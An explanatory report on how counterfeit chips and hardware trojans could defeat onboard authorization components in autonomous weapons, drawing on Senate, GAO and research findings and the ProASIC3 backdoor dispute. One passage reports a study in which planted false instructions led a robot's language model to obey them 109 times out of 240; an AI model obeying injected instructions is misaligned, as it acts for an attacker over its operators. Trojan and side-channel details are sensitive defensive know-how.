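# Counterfeit chips and hardware trojans in the components that authorize weapons

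## What an onboard authorization chip does and how a bad part defeats it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Several recent proposals for autonomous machines put a separate check between the machine's software and its ability to act. In a weapon, that check would be an authorization component, an onboard chip or part of a chip that blocks any action until it has verified a signed order from someone entitled to give it.

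Nuclear weapons have had similar devices for decades. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes permissive action links, the coded switches in American nuclear weapons, as a supplement to the administrative controls over the weapons' use. The US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) aims for a weapon to "always" work when the President authorizes its use and "never" work otherwise.

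The authorization check has to run on the weapon itself because radio links fail. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into machines, includes an onboard device that blocks any drone manoeuvre outside the authorized mission, with or without a link. Its example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons to a later paper. If a commander revokes the mission while the drone is out of contact, the revocation takes effect only once the link returns. Until then, only the device enforces limits on the drone. Weapon builders often buy this device from another company, which contracts a factory to make it.

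### One order, step by step

The check uses digital signatures. A signer holds a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signature verification uses the public key to calculate whether the holder of the private key signed a given message.

Take an order that allows one particular drone to strike inside a marked area during the next two hours. The command post writes the order in a fixed format, signs it and transmits it. On board, the sequence runs like this:

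1. The message and its signature arrive over the radio and pass to the authorization component.
2. The component puts the message through a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. An altered order gives a different digest, and nobody can feasibly construct two orders that share one.
3. The component feeds the digest, the signature and a stored public key into the verification calculation. The answer is a single bit: 1 if the signature fits this message and this key, 0 if it does not.
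4. The component compares the remaining fields of the order with its own records: the drone's identity, the time, the orders it has already carried out.
5. If everything passes, the component sets an output, perhaps one wire, to "enable". Otherwise the output stays at "block".

Steps 2 and 3 follow the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from NIST, the US standards agency, although EdDSA, one of its three approved methods, takes the whole message and skips the separate digest. The standard covers how to determine whether a signature is valid, but leaves the response to an invalid one to the organization's own policy, so the weapon's designers choose whether to block.

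Step 4 exists because an order signed yesterday still has a valid signature today. In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) address this by putting the robot's identity, an expiry time and a one-time number inside the signed message. Their working check is for civil robots, such as hospital couriers, that use an AI language model to plan their moves. In 240 live trials, they planted false instructions in the model's input. The model followed them 109 times, and the check blocked all 109 resulting actions.

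The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, argues that an "enable" permission should lapse if the sensor data, the target track or the policy changes before the weapon acts. Otherwise the weapon can act on permission that was correct when granted but no longer fits the situation.

Chepuri and Srivastava state that their proofs assume no attacker can modify the check, its clock or its records. A fake or altered chip breaks that assumption, so the proofs no longer apply.

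### Where the chip comes from

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. An authorization component could be a custom chip (ASIC), whose circuit is designed for one use, or an FPGA, a grid of general-purpose logic that the buyer configures after it leaves the factory. Either may also be a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) part, sold on the open market and not designed for the military.

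The type of chip affects what the manufacturer and the buyer know. A foundry that makes a custom authorization chip has the whole circuit design and can work out which section matters. A foundry that makes an FPGA does not know what design the buyer will load onto it. The maker of a COTS part may not know that it will end up in a weapon, but the buyer has no design files to compare it with.

| Stage | What happens |
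|---|---|
| Design | Engineers write the circuit as code, add blocks bought from other firms, and use software to produce the layout, a geometric drawing of the circuit |
| Verification | Engineers simulate the design and compare it with the specification |
| Mask | A mask shop turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing the circuit |
| Wafer fabrication | A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuit on discs of silicon |
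| Packaging | A plant cuts the discs into single chips and seals each in a case with metal contacts |
| Test | Machines feed inputs to each chip and compare the outputs with the expected ones |
| Configuration | The maker or buyer loads keys, settings and software, and in an FPGA the logic itself |
| Distribution | Distributors and brokers store, resell and ship the parts |
| Use | A contractor builds the chip into a weapon, and depots later repair the weapon and replace parts |

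Chips are usually designed and fabricated by different companies, because few designers can afford a modern factory. As Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, the designer sends the layout files to the foundry, and many people handle the masks and wafers. The designer relies on all of them to reproduce the layout exactly, and nobody can patch the silicon afterwards.

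Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, conclude that someone can add a malicious circuit to a chip at only three points: design, integration (where the purchased blocks join the design) and manufacturing. They rate the threat 10 out of 10 when insiders at all three points work together, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. These scores only rank the combinations. They reason that a designer knows the circuit well enough to hide something in it, while a manufacturer must fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where an inspector might notice it.

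That may underestimate the threat from the manufacturer. Dorschel and colleagues describe a change that adds no circuitry, in which someone replaces one standard cell (a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate) with a similar-looking cell from the same library. One person at the foundry with access to the files could do it, and everyone else there would then produce the altered chip by following normal procedures.

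The limit of three entry points also applies only to circuits built into the silicon. An FPGA gets its logic when it is configured, so someone who alters that configuration can achieve much the same result years later, in a repair depot. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, consider programming and repair the most likely points for this kind of tampering, because legitimate reprogramming is routine there and can hide it.

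### Counterfeits and trojans

A counterfeit part is one whose identity, origin or history is misrepresented. DoD's contract clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), is narrower in that it counts a part as counterfeit only if someone knowingly misrepresented it. The clause covers unauthorized copies, genuine chips with a false grade, serial number or date code, and used chips sold as new.

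Counterfeiters usually want money. They buy discarded electronics cheaply, remove the chips from the circuit boards, clean them, mark them with a recent date, and sell them at the price of new ones. Such a chip may well run the verification calculation correctly on the bench, but it may then fail in the cold at altitude, or after a month. Nobody can predict which, because the part's real history is unknown.

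A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuit that makes it misbehave. Puschner, Moos and colleagues write in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* that DoD was the first to discuss trojans publicly, in 2005. The attacker wants control and needs the altered chip to work flawlessly until the chosen moment, because an unreliable part would draw the attention of people who might open it up.

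A hardware trojan has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) lists rare values, rare sequences of inputs and delays as typical triggers. *SenTrojan* (2026) gives a single random input 1,024 bits long as an ideal case.

Random testing is unlikely to find a long trigger, because an input of n bits can take 2ⁿ values. A machine that tried a billion random inputs per second would need nearly 600 years on average to hit a 64-bit trigger, and finding a 1,024-bit trigger this way is infeasible. An authorization component is especially hard to test this way because digests and signatures look random, so no single input stands out as suspicious.

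Factory and acceptance tests check that a chip works correctly on the inputs tried. Thummala and colleagues judge that these tests give negligible protection against a change that leaves normal behaviour intact. The tests are better at catching counterfeits, because some are broken, but a worn chip that still works will pass.

A counterfeit chip can also contain a trojan. An attacker could sell altered chips through the same brokers who sell relabelled scrap, and a buyer who cannot trace a part's origin has little defence against either.

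### Four ways the check can fail

A **false accept** occurs when the check passes an order it should reject. It violates the rule that a weapon must never operate without valid authorization. It is also the most valuable payload for an attacker designing a trojan, because it lets them command the weapon through its own safeguard.

A **false refusal** occurs when the check rejects an order it should pass, leaving the weapon unusable when its commander needs it. An attacker could cause this deliberately with a kill switch, one of the payloads that Puschner and colleagues mention, but a worn-out counterfeit can also cause it by accident.

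Accidental faults tend to make the chip refuse authorization. Verification succeeds only if a long calculation comes out exactly right, so a random error in the digest or the arithmetic nearly always makes a valid signature fail and almost never makes an invalid one pass. However, a fault in the final bit or the output wire can leave the output stuck at "enable" as easily as at "block". Counterfeits therefore mainly threaten the "always" requirement, that a weapon works when authorized, and pose a smaller and less predictable threat to the "never" requirement, that it doesn't work otherwise. A trojan's designer can choose which requirement to defeat.

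**A replaced public key** can defeat the chip even if its circuit is perfect. If someone substitutes their own public key for the commander's, the chip will accept that person's orders and reject the commander's. NIST allows anyone to know the public key but requires protection against its modification or substitution. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), Wu, Wang and Zhang, who work for a Chinese security vendor, model their company's own protocol. The ordinary route to a protected action in that model requires five independently controlled parties, but three are enough when someone can replace a certificate (a signed record that ties a public key to its owner).

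A chip can leak information through a trojan or through a side channel, which is a physical by-product of computing such as power use or radio emission. *TrojanLoC* (2025) lists leakage as one of the four effects of trojans, along with changed function, denial of service and degraded performance.

Leakage is disastrous for a device that signs orders, because anyone who extracts the private key can sign whatever they like. A device that only verifies orders has no private key, so an attacker who read its entire memory would find the public key, which isn't secret and can't be used to sign orders. A lock that compares an entered code with a stored one is more vulnerable to leakage than a verifier, because an attacker who reads its memory may learn the code.

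Real chips often do more than one job, though. If an authorization chip also decrypts incoming orders or signs its own status reports, it holds secret keys. Forden (2019), in *Arms Control Opportunities from Inherently Safe and Secure Nuclear Command, Control*, identifies encryption keys in computer memory as a potential weak spot in nuclear command systems. An adversary could also learn from a leak that a weapon has just received permission to fire.

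None of these failures requires anyone to break the cryptography. Let F be the chance that an outsider forges a signature, and W the chance that the component's output is "enable" when a correct check with the right key would give "block". Then

P(false accept) ≤ F + W.

Cryptographers have made F small enough to ignore in practice, and longer keys make it smaller still. NIST does not expect the signature methods in its older standard to withstand a large quantum computer. *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues, 2024) specifies a replacement, ML-DSA, that is believed to withstand one. Adopting ML-DSA would keep F small for the life of the weapon but would not reduce W, which depends on who designed, made, configured and handled the chip.

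Even if an uncompromised authorization chip blocks an order, the weapon can still fire if its software can reach the firing circuit some other way. Wu and colleagues distinguish between approving an action and the action happening, and count it as a bypass when the action happens by a route that avoids the check.

### What the public record shows

No public document records a counterfeit or trojan compromising an authorization component in a fielded weapon. This is only limited reassurance, because governments publish very little about how these components work, a successful trojan would show no effect until someone used it, and a military that found one would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

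For nuclear weapons, the public can learn that the devices exist and roughly what they are for. Sandia, the US laboratory that designs permissive action links, reports in *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* (Sandia Lab News) that it has delivered a new system for managing their codes, with hardware and software at headquarters and at bases in the field. For autonomous systems, the open literature is mostly proposals. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a dedicated processor to AI chips to enforce rules and prove compliance, and extends the idea to military AI. It lists a compromised manufacturing process among the ways to defeat the scheme.

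Evidence about bad parts has to come from chips that did not control whether a weapon could fire. Some of it concerns counterfeits in military supplies, where US Senate investigators counted about 1,800 suspected cases. Some concerns commercial chips with access functions that their buyers did not know about. The rest comes from laboratories, including A2, a trojan that needs only one added gate. This evidence can establish how often bad parts get into military equipment, how small a working trojan can be, and how good anyone is at finding one.

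## Counterfeit parts in US weapons and the rules that followed

The largest public count of suspect parts in American military equipment comes from the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012), which covers 2009 and 2010. Most of the detail about particular weapons comes from the committee's November 2011 hearing, printed as *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012).

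The committee's staff asked some large defense contractors, and some of the companies that test parts for them, to list the suspected counterfeits they had found over two years. The companies listed about 1,800 cases, covering roughly a million parts. Under industry standards, only a chip's manufacturer can declare it counterfeit, so an independent laboratory can at most call it "suspect counterfeit".

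Nobody knows what share of military parts that million represents. The true number is probably higher, because the staff questioned only part of the industry and contractors could report only what they had noticed. There is also no total count of military parts to compare it with. One figure repeated at the hearing, that as many as 15% of the spare and replacement chips the Pentagon buys are counterfeit, is best treated as a guess because it comes from unnamed experts in a 2008 *BusinessWeek* article.

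The inquiry's best-known figure, that 70% of the counterfeits came from China, is based on about 100 of the 1,800 cases. Staff selected these cases and traced each part back from buyer to seller. More than 70% of the trails ended in China, and nearly all the others ended at known resale points for Chinese parts in Canada and Britain. Because staff chose the cases, the percentage is at best a rough guide to the whole million parts. It is also based on where someone sold each part, which may be far from the factory that made the chip. Much of the counterfeiters' raw material is electronic scrap from the United States and other rich countries.

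### Three systems in detail

The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense missile (THAAD) shoots down incoming ballistic missiles. In September 2010 the Missile Defense Agency, the part of DoD that buys it, learned that its mission computers contained suspect memory chips. More than 1,700 of these chips had come from an independent distributor, a dealer that the chip's maker has not authorized. (Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, named Honeywell as the subcontractor that bought them. The agency's director, General Patrick O'Reilly, named Orbital.)

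One chip out of several hundred failed an electrical test. Engineers investigated and found several date codes in the lot and signs that the chips had been used before. If that one chip had passed, the others might well have stayed in the hardware. The repair required removing almost 800 chips from assembled hardware and replacing them, and one of the affected computers had already flown in a flight test. The work cost about $2.7 million, which the government paid because the ten-year-old contract had no clause putting the cost on the contractor. According to the agency, the missile would probably have failed if the chips had failed.

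The Navy's P-8A Poseidon, a Boeing 737 converted to hunt submarines and ships, has a module that warns the pilot when ice builds up on the aircraft. In December 2009 one of these modules failed on Boeing's flight line because a chip had fallen out of its socket and was rattling inside. BAE Systems, which makes the module, examined dozens of other chips from the same lot. It found bent leads (the metal legs that connect a chip to its board), inconsistent markings and signs of sanding. Chips that should have been identical were different sizes. They were used parts made to look like new ones from Xilinx, a company best known for its FPGAs.

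BAE had bought about 300 of the chips from Tandex Test Labs in California, which it had hired to find the parts and screen them for counterfeits. Tandex screened the first 50 and shipped the other 250 or so without inspecting them. Tandex had bought the chips from Abacus Technologies in Florida, which had bought them from an affiliate of A Access Electronics in Shenzhen, China.

In January 2010 BAE told Boeing that the chips were unacceptable for use and recommended replacing them. By June BAE was calling them a long-term reliability concern that customers could fix at their convenience. Boeing's commercial division decided to replace a module only when it came in for repair anyway, and its procedures did not require it to notify the Navy of that decision. Boeing told the Navy in August 2011, after the committee had started asking questions, in a message headed "Priority: Critical" that called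 for immediate replacement. Boeing replaced the module on the affected test aircraft that October, 21 months after BAE's initial recommendation.

The third case reached a weapon's targeting equipment. The SH-60B, a Navy helicopter, carries an infrared night-vision system with a laser that it uses to target its Hellfire missiles. Raytheon delivered three of these systems with suspect transistors inside their interference filters. The transistors had changed hands six times on the way:

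1. Huajie Electronics, in Shenzhen, sold them to Pivotal Electronics, a British distributor.
2. Pivotal sold them to E-Warehouse, in California.
3. E-Warehouse sold them in April 2008 to Thomson Broadcast, in Massachusetts.
4. Thomson sent them to Technology Conservation Group (TCG) as scrap, mixed into 72 pounds of surplus parts.
5. TCG, which both recycles and distributes electronics, thought the packaging looked original. It sold them as new to Texas Spectrum Electronics in July 2010.
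6. Texas Spectrum sold Raytheon the filters that contained them.

TCG later offered more transistors from the same lot to two other buyers. Both turned them down, and a laboratory working for one of the buyers told TCG that the parts were suspect. TCG didn't tell Texas Spectrum. Raytheon found out from the Senate's investigators and alerted the Navy in September 2011. One of the three systems had gone to a warship in the Pacific. The Navy told the committee that the helicopter could not fly its Hellfire missions against surface targets without a working infrared system.

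In all three cases, the parts were already in finished equipment when someone noticed them. An electrical fault exposed the first batch, a loose chip exposed the second, and a congressional inquiry exposed the third.

### How a used chip becomes a new one

Tom Sharpe, vice president of SMT Corporation, which distributes and tests electronic parts, visited Shantou, China, in July 2008. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he saw heaps of discarded circuit boards, and chips from those boards that had been washed in a river and were drying on its bank.

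After cleaning the chip, the counterfeiter sands off its part number, date code and grade markings, and hides the scratches under a new black coating, a step known as blacktopping. The counterfeiter then prints or lasers on new markings, which may show a recent date, or a higher speed or wider temperature range than the chip ever had. A commercial chip can be sold as military grade this way, at a military price. Refurbishing the leads hides the chip's earlier use on a circuit board.

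Sharpe's interpreter told him that local buyers paid 70% less for such parts and expected up to 15% of them to be dead. The rest work, at least at first, but may have hidden damage. Heat from removing a chip can crack its seal, letting in moisture that corrodes it months later. Static electricity can weaken a circuit without breaking it.

Inspectors look for traces of the process, and counterfeiters adapt. Wiping a chip with acetone used to remove a false coating, but in August 2009 SMT reported a coating that acetone doesn't dissolve. In June 2011 it reported a way of removing markings that needs no new coating, and in November 2011 a way of resurfacing ceramic chips.

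Some engineers doubt that a counterfeit part matters once it has passed its tests. The Boeing engineer who dealt with the P-8A's counterfeits told the committee that many used parts are as reliable as new ones. Service records from L-3 Communications give this view some support. In 2010 the company noticed that the failure rate of a Samsung memory chip in its cockpit displays had jumped from 8.5% to 27%, and it discovered that the chips were suspect. It had already installed them in more than 500 displays for military transport aircraft and helicopters, but its records for one of those aircraft, the C-27J, showed no abnormal failures.

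The chip makers disagreed. Xilinx wrote that the chips in the P-8A might work at first, but that predicting how long they would last would be next to impossible. O'Reilly made the same point about missiles, saying that a used part that passes a test today may still be near the end of its life.

O'Reilly's argument is the stronger one for an authorization component. A cockpit display runs on every flight, so crews notice failures, mechanics replace the part, and a good service record can build up quickly. The authorization component in a munition might run only during occasional checks and once in actual use. It would have little service history, and the first failure anyone noticed could happen when the weapon was used.

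### What GAO bought

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested the market by creating a fake company. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) reports that investigators gave the company fictitious employees and a website, then applied to three internet platforms where vendors sell military-grade parts. Two platforms accepted the company, and none of the three contacted its references.

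GAO placed 16 orders, asking each time for new parts in their original packaging:

- Seven were for real part numbers that had become rare or obsolete.
- Five were for real part numbers with date codes later than the last date of manufacture.
- Four were for part numbers that did not exist.

Vendors filled all 16 orders. SMT examined the 12 purchases with real part numbers and judged all of them suspect counterfeit. The other four were for parts that did not exist, which forty vendors had offered to supply. GAO did not test these four because there were no genuine versions to compare them with.

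None of this shows how common counterfeits are, and GAO said that its sample could not be generalized. No seller could have honestly filled nine of the 16 orders, so those nine tested only whether sellers would cheat. GAO also chose among the lowest prices. Its requests drew responses from 396 vendors, 25 of them American, but all 16 purchases came from China. The first seven orders are more informative, because an honest seller could in principle have filled them, yet none produced a genuine part.

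The laboratory's results also show which inspections work. Adding them up across the 12 purchases gives this:

| Inspection | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|
| Looking at the outside for scratches, mismatched colours and bent leads | 12 of 12 |
| Examining the surface with an electron microscope | 10 of 12 |
| Opening the case and examining the silicon | 9 of 12 |
| Measuring which metals the leads contain | 6 of 12 |
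| Wiping with ordinary solvents | 4 of 6 |
| Applying a stronger solvent that breaks down epoxy | 3 of 4 |
| X-raying the inside | 3 of 12 |
| Measuring the case | 1 of 12 |
| Checking that the leads take solder | 1 of 12 |

Careful external inspection caught every fake, which is encouraging, although these were the cheapest fakes on the market. The stronger solvent revealed another manufacturer's name and part number on one batch. When the laboratory opened chips from another purchase, it found silicon made by a competitor.

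In three of the 12 purchases, the silicon passed inspection. Those chips may have been the right type with a false history, which is the hardest kind of counterfeit for an electrical test to catch. None of the nine inspections was an electrical test, so the results don't show how many of the chips would have worked. Sanding marks, for example, show that someone lied about the part, but not whether its circuit computes correctly.

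The orders were for types of parts used in weapons. One was a memory chip found in at least 41 weapon systems, including the Trident submarine. GAO did not check whether counterfeits had reached any of those systems.

### How many chips to test

Opening a chip's case destroys the chip, so a buyer can do that to only a sample. Suppose a lot of 1,000 chips contains 20 counterfeits, and the buyer picks 50 at random for a test that never makes a mistake. The first chip is genuine with probability 980/1000. If it is, the second is genuine with probability 979/999, and so on through 50 picks:

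P(missing all 20) = 980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 931/951 ≈ 0.35.

The buyer therefore accepts the lot with its counterfeits about 35% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one counterfeit, the buyer must test about 140 chips. If the test destroys them, the buyer loses about one-seventh of the lot.

| Chips tested, out of 1,000 | Chance of missing all 20 counterfeits | Chance of missing a single bad chip |
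|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 95% |
| 138 | 5% | 86% |
| 300 | less than 0.1% | 70% |

The right-hand column matters more for sabotage. Counterfeiters need to sell in bulk, so testing a sample can catch some of their chips. A saboteur who wanted to control one weapon could slip a single altered chip into a lot of 1,000, and the buyer would have to test 950 of them for a 95% chance of catching it.

Real inspections miss counterfeits more often than this calculation suggests. If the test recognizes a counterfeit only half the time, 138 tests miss all 20 in about 24% of lots instead of 5%. The calculation also assumes that the chips are picked at random. Some counterfeiters cut up a reel of genuine parts and splice the pieces into the beginning, middle and end of several reels of fakes, where they know buyers take samples. Tandex, for example, looked at the first 50 of BAE's chips. In L-3's case,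 the Chinese supplier chose the 18 chips to be tested. They passed as authentic, and the supplier then sold 10,000 more, which L-3 could accept without further tests under its rules at the time.

Testing every chip avoids the sampling problem, but the test must leave the chip intact. Tests that do so include X-rays, careful visual inspection and measurements of the chip's power use.

### The rules since 2011

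In June 2009, before Congress acted, the Missile Defense Agency began requiring contractors to use parts from the original maker or its authorized dealers, and to get the agency's approval for parts from any other source. Its inspectors visited 51 independent distributors and rated more than 60% of them a moderate or high risk for supplying counterfeits. Contractors outside the agency's programs had fewer restrictions. According to ERAI, an industry body, the Senate inquiry exposed a supply chain that relied on hundreds of unvetted independent distributors.

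Levin and John McCain, the committee's senior Republican, put their remedies into section 818 of the 2012 defense authorization act. President Obama signed it in December 2011, five months before the final report came out. Its main provisions are these:

- Contractors generally cannot bill the government for counterfeit parts or for the work of replacing them, as happened with THAAD.
- A contractor that has reason to suspect a counterfeit must report it within 60 days to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), where members warn each other about bad parts and the companies that sell them.
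- Contractors must buy from original makers or their authorized dealers where they can.
- Customs officers may show a suspect chip's full markings to the company whose name is on it. In 2008 they had begun blacking out the codes in the photographs they sent, although chip makers had been able to settle almost 85% of such requests quickly.
- Trafficking in counterfeit military goods carries up to 20 years in prison for a first offence.

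DoD implemented the act through contract clauses in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The 2014 clause, which limits "counterfeit" to knowing misrepresentation, applies mainly to larger contractors. They must run a system for catching counterfeits that covers training, inspection, tracing parts to their source, and reporting. If the system is inadequate, DoD can withhold payments.

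The 2016 clause also applies to smaller companies and sets an order of preference for sources. While a part is still in production or in stock, contractors must get it from the maker, an authorized dealer, or a supplier that buys only from those sources. When it is neither, they may use a supplier they have approved themselves, but they are responsible for the part's authenticity. If they have to use any other source, they must notify DoD and inspect and test the part.

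The rules therefore discourage open-market buying without ending it. They could hardly end it, because weapons stay in service long after their chips go out of production, and someone has to find spares. Levin pointed out that a chip may be in production for 18 months and the weapon that uses it in service for 18 years.

Reporting was the weakest part of the old system. Contractors and others filed only 271 reports of suspect counterfeits with GIDEP in 2009 and 2010, according to The Express Tribune's coverage of the Senate report. Even if each report covered a different one of the 1,800 cases, about 85% went unreported. When no one reports a suspect part, the next buyer goes to the same seller. Hong Dark Electronic Trade, the Shenzhen company behind L-3's memory chips, supplied roughly 84,000 suspect parts to the military supply chain, according to Defense Daily.

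It's unclear how much reporting has improved. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, treats both the DFARS rules and the 60-day deadline as current. He asks how many contractors have missed the deadline, what DoD did about those that failed to report, which weapons have the highest share of potential counterfeits, and whether DoD buys refurbished components sold as new. Levin was asking much the same questions in 2011. Grassley's questions suggest that DoD doesn't routinely publish the answers.

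Prosecutors have charged some of the sellers. VisionTech Components, a Florida company, imported nearly 60,000 counterfeit chips from China and sold them as "military grade". Its administrator, Stephanie McCloskey, received a 38-month prison sentence in what the Semiconductor Industry Association described as the first felony conviction for trafficking in counterfeit chips. VisionTech had about 1,100 customers. One shipment of 75 chips was for equipment that helps ships and land units tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, which makes this the documented case closest to the decision to fire.

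Grassley cites a later fraud, exposed in 2019, in which a company sold the military and other buyers more than $20 million of Chinese goods as American-made. The goods included 200 parkas for troops in Afghanistan that were supposed to hide the wearer from night-vision goggles but didn't. Buyers often can't identify a re-marked chip by looking at it, just as soldiers couldn't see that the parkas were defective.

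Rules against counterfeits don't cover genuine chips from factories the US government distrusts, so Congress has restricted those separately. Starting in December 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defense authorization act bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies. Congress also barred DoD from buying covered printed circuit boards, the panels that chips sit on, from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea starting January 1, 2027. DoD has been writing the contract rules for the circuit board ban in 2026.

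Both bans depend on knowing where a part came from. Counterfeiters can falsely mark a chip as American as easily as they can mark it as new, so a ban on certain factories works only as well as the checks that verify the origin on the label.

### Whether any of it was sabotage

None of the documented cases showed a deliberate attempt to make a weapon fail or misbehave, and all were consistent with a trade in cheap scrap. Richard Hillman, who led GAO's investigation, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the vendors looked like boiler-room operations that would supply anything for money.

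The closest thing to an allegation in the hearing record comes from Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association. He wrote that a Homeland Security official had admitted that DoD bought counterfeit electronics with embedded security risks. But the words he quoted from the official were about consumer electronics that arrived with malicious software already installed, which is a real problem but a different one from an altered chip in a weapon.

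The absence of a case is less reassuring because the investigators weren't looking for one. GAO's chief scientist said that malicious intent was outside the scope of its work. The laboratory tests were good at finding false labels and mismatched silicon, but a hardware trojan in a correctly labelled new chip would show neither. O'Reilly warned that a counterfeit might contain a hidden function for disabling a missile, and that detecting one "would be a difficult undertaking". The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) calls the chips in Air Force weapons, including custom chips and FPGAs, an obvious target for malicious acts, but it doesn't report an attack.

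GAO's investigators requested parts by number, usually received quotes within a day, and bought from sellers they did not know. Their purchases show how easily an attacker could sell altered chips through the same trade. Targeting a particular weapon would be harder, since parts with the same number may go into dozens of different systems.

The cases do show that chips of unknown age and origin have reached missile computers, targeting systems and aircraft. The threat to an authorization component depends on the kind of chip. FPGAs and COTS parts have a resale market and a supply of scrap, while a custom chip made for one weapon has little resale market and would rarely turn up in scrap. But even a custom chip relies on ordinary parts, such as the memory that holds its public key and the regulator that supplies its power. GAO ordered both types of part and received suspect counterfeits each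 time. If a worn memory chip corrupts the stored key, the component will reject every valid order.

One precaution for a weapon that will serve for decades is to buy all the spares at the start, while the maker still sells them. This means spending money early on parts that may never be needed, but it avoids having to search the open market for an authorization chip twenty years later.

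## Hidden access functions found in two chips on sale

A new, genuine and correctly labelled chip can still have a function that its buyer does not know about. Researchers have found such functions in two products on open sale. One is the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Actel, later part of Microsemi, promoted for military use. The other is the FM11RF08S, a chip for contactless access cards from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. Each had undocumented functions protected by a secret key that was the same across its product line.

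The researchers called both functions backdoors. In the broad dictionary sense, a backdoor is any undocumented way into a system or its data. That definition covers both a test port that an engineer forgot to close and a secret entrance made for a spy, so the term does not imply any particular motive.

### The ProASIC3

Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs, a London company, picked the ProASIC3 chip because of its reputation for security. Actel advertised it as having "one of the highest levels of design security in the industry" and said that nobody could read a customer's design back out of a programmed chip. Their 2012 paper, *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, lists weapons, guidance and flight control among the chip's uses. Skorobogatov and Woods found these through Google searches and did not examine a weapon.

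Like most chips, the ProASIC3 has a test port, a few pins through which the factory checks the chip and the customer loads a design. Actel did not publish the port's commands, but the researchers learned the ones customers normally use from readable names in the programming files that Actel's design software produced. They then tried the commands that did not appear in the files and found that many had working circuitry behind them. Some led to stored values that differed from chip to chip and could not be changed, which suggested that the factory had written and locked them. One command did nothing without a 128-bit key.

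Trying every 128-bit key is infeasible, so the researchers measured the chip's power use while it checked their guesses. A chip may draw slightly different power when part of a guess is right. If the measurements revealed one bit at a time, finding the whole key would take at most 256 guesses, though each guess might need a great many measurements.

The ProASIC3 resisted this unusually well because its internal clock was unstable, its other circuits were noisy, and the signal that could reveal the key was about 100 times weaker than normal. Skorobogatov and Woods estimated that extracting the key with ordinary laboratory equipment would take 2,000 years. They extracted it in 32 hours with a sensor that Quo Vadis Labs had patented, built from less than $100 of components.

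The key opened a factory test and debugging mode that made locked values writable, including memory that the factory had fixed. It didn't immediately give access to the customer's design, but the researchers could read that once they had worked out what the individual control settings did. They also reported that an attacker could change the cryptographic keys or permanently damage the chip.

The same key worked on three related product families (Igloo, Fusion and SmartFusion), so an attacker would need to do the 32 hours of work only once. No software update could remove the function, because it was in the silicon.

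If an authorization component were built on this FPGA, someone with the key and access to the test port could replace the commander's public key or load new logic that always outputs "enable". The chip would still be a genuine part from an authorized dealer, so the rules against counterfeits would not help.

The attacker needs to reach the port. Microsemi pointed out that the researchers had connected their own hardware to the chip's pins. That would be hard to do to a missile in flight but much easier in a repair depot. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, one hardware designer wrote that the port usually connects to nothing once a product is in the field, but another always wired it to a processor so that customers could install updates. Anyone who took over that processor could reach the port without opening the case.

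### The dispute over who put it there

An early draft of the paper leaked on 28 May 2012, and news outlets soon ran headlines accusing China of planting backdoors in American military chips. The researchers had helped cause the confusion. In a letter to government officials the year before, they had described an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". They meant Actel, but a reader could easily take "the manufacturer" to be a Chinese factory. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip Used by U.S. Military* wrongly described Microsemi as Chinese in its headline. It is unclear whether the chips came from mainland China. One commenter on Schneier's blog traced them to UMC, a Taiwanese company.

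In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denied that he or Woods had ever said that the Chinese put a backdoor in Actel's chips.

Robert Graham of Errata Security also made a good technical case against the theory that a factory in China had added the function. He argued that adding something this complex to someone else's finished design would be prohibitively difficult. He thought Actel had probably included it for debugging, perhaps inside a ready-made test port design bought from another firm. His one reservation was that a factory could much more easily flip a single bit to turn on a function that the designer had included but meant to disable.

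Microsemi answered on 31 May that it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment. It said that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". It acknowledged an internal test facility, but said that this was disabled in every chip it shipped and would open only with a passcode set by the customer. It added that worried customers could choose the highest security setting, which blocked passcodes altogether.

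The researchers disputed each of these assurances. According to their reply on Schneier on Security, the customer's passcode protected the test facility only if the customer also set a special fuse, which Microsemi did not tell customers about. The researchers' sensor could extract the passcode anyway, and they could also defeat the highest setting by inducing faults in the chip.

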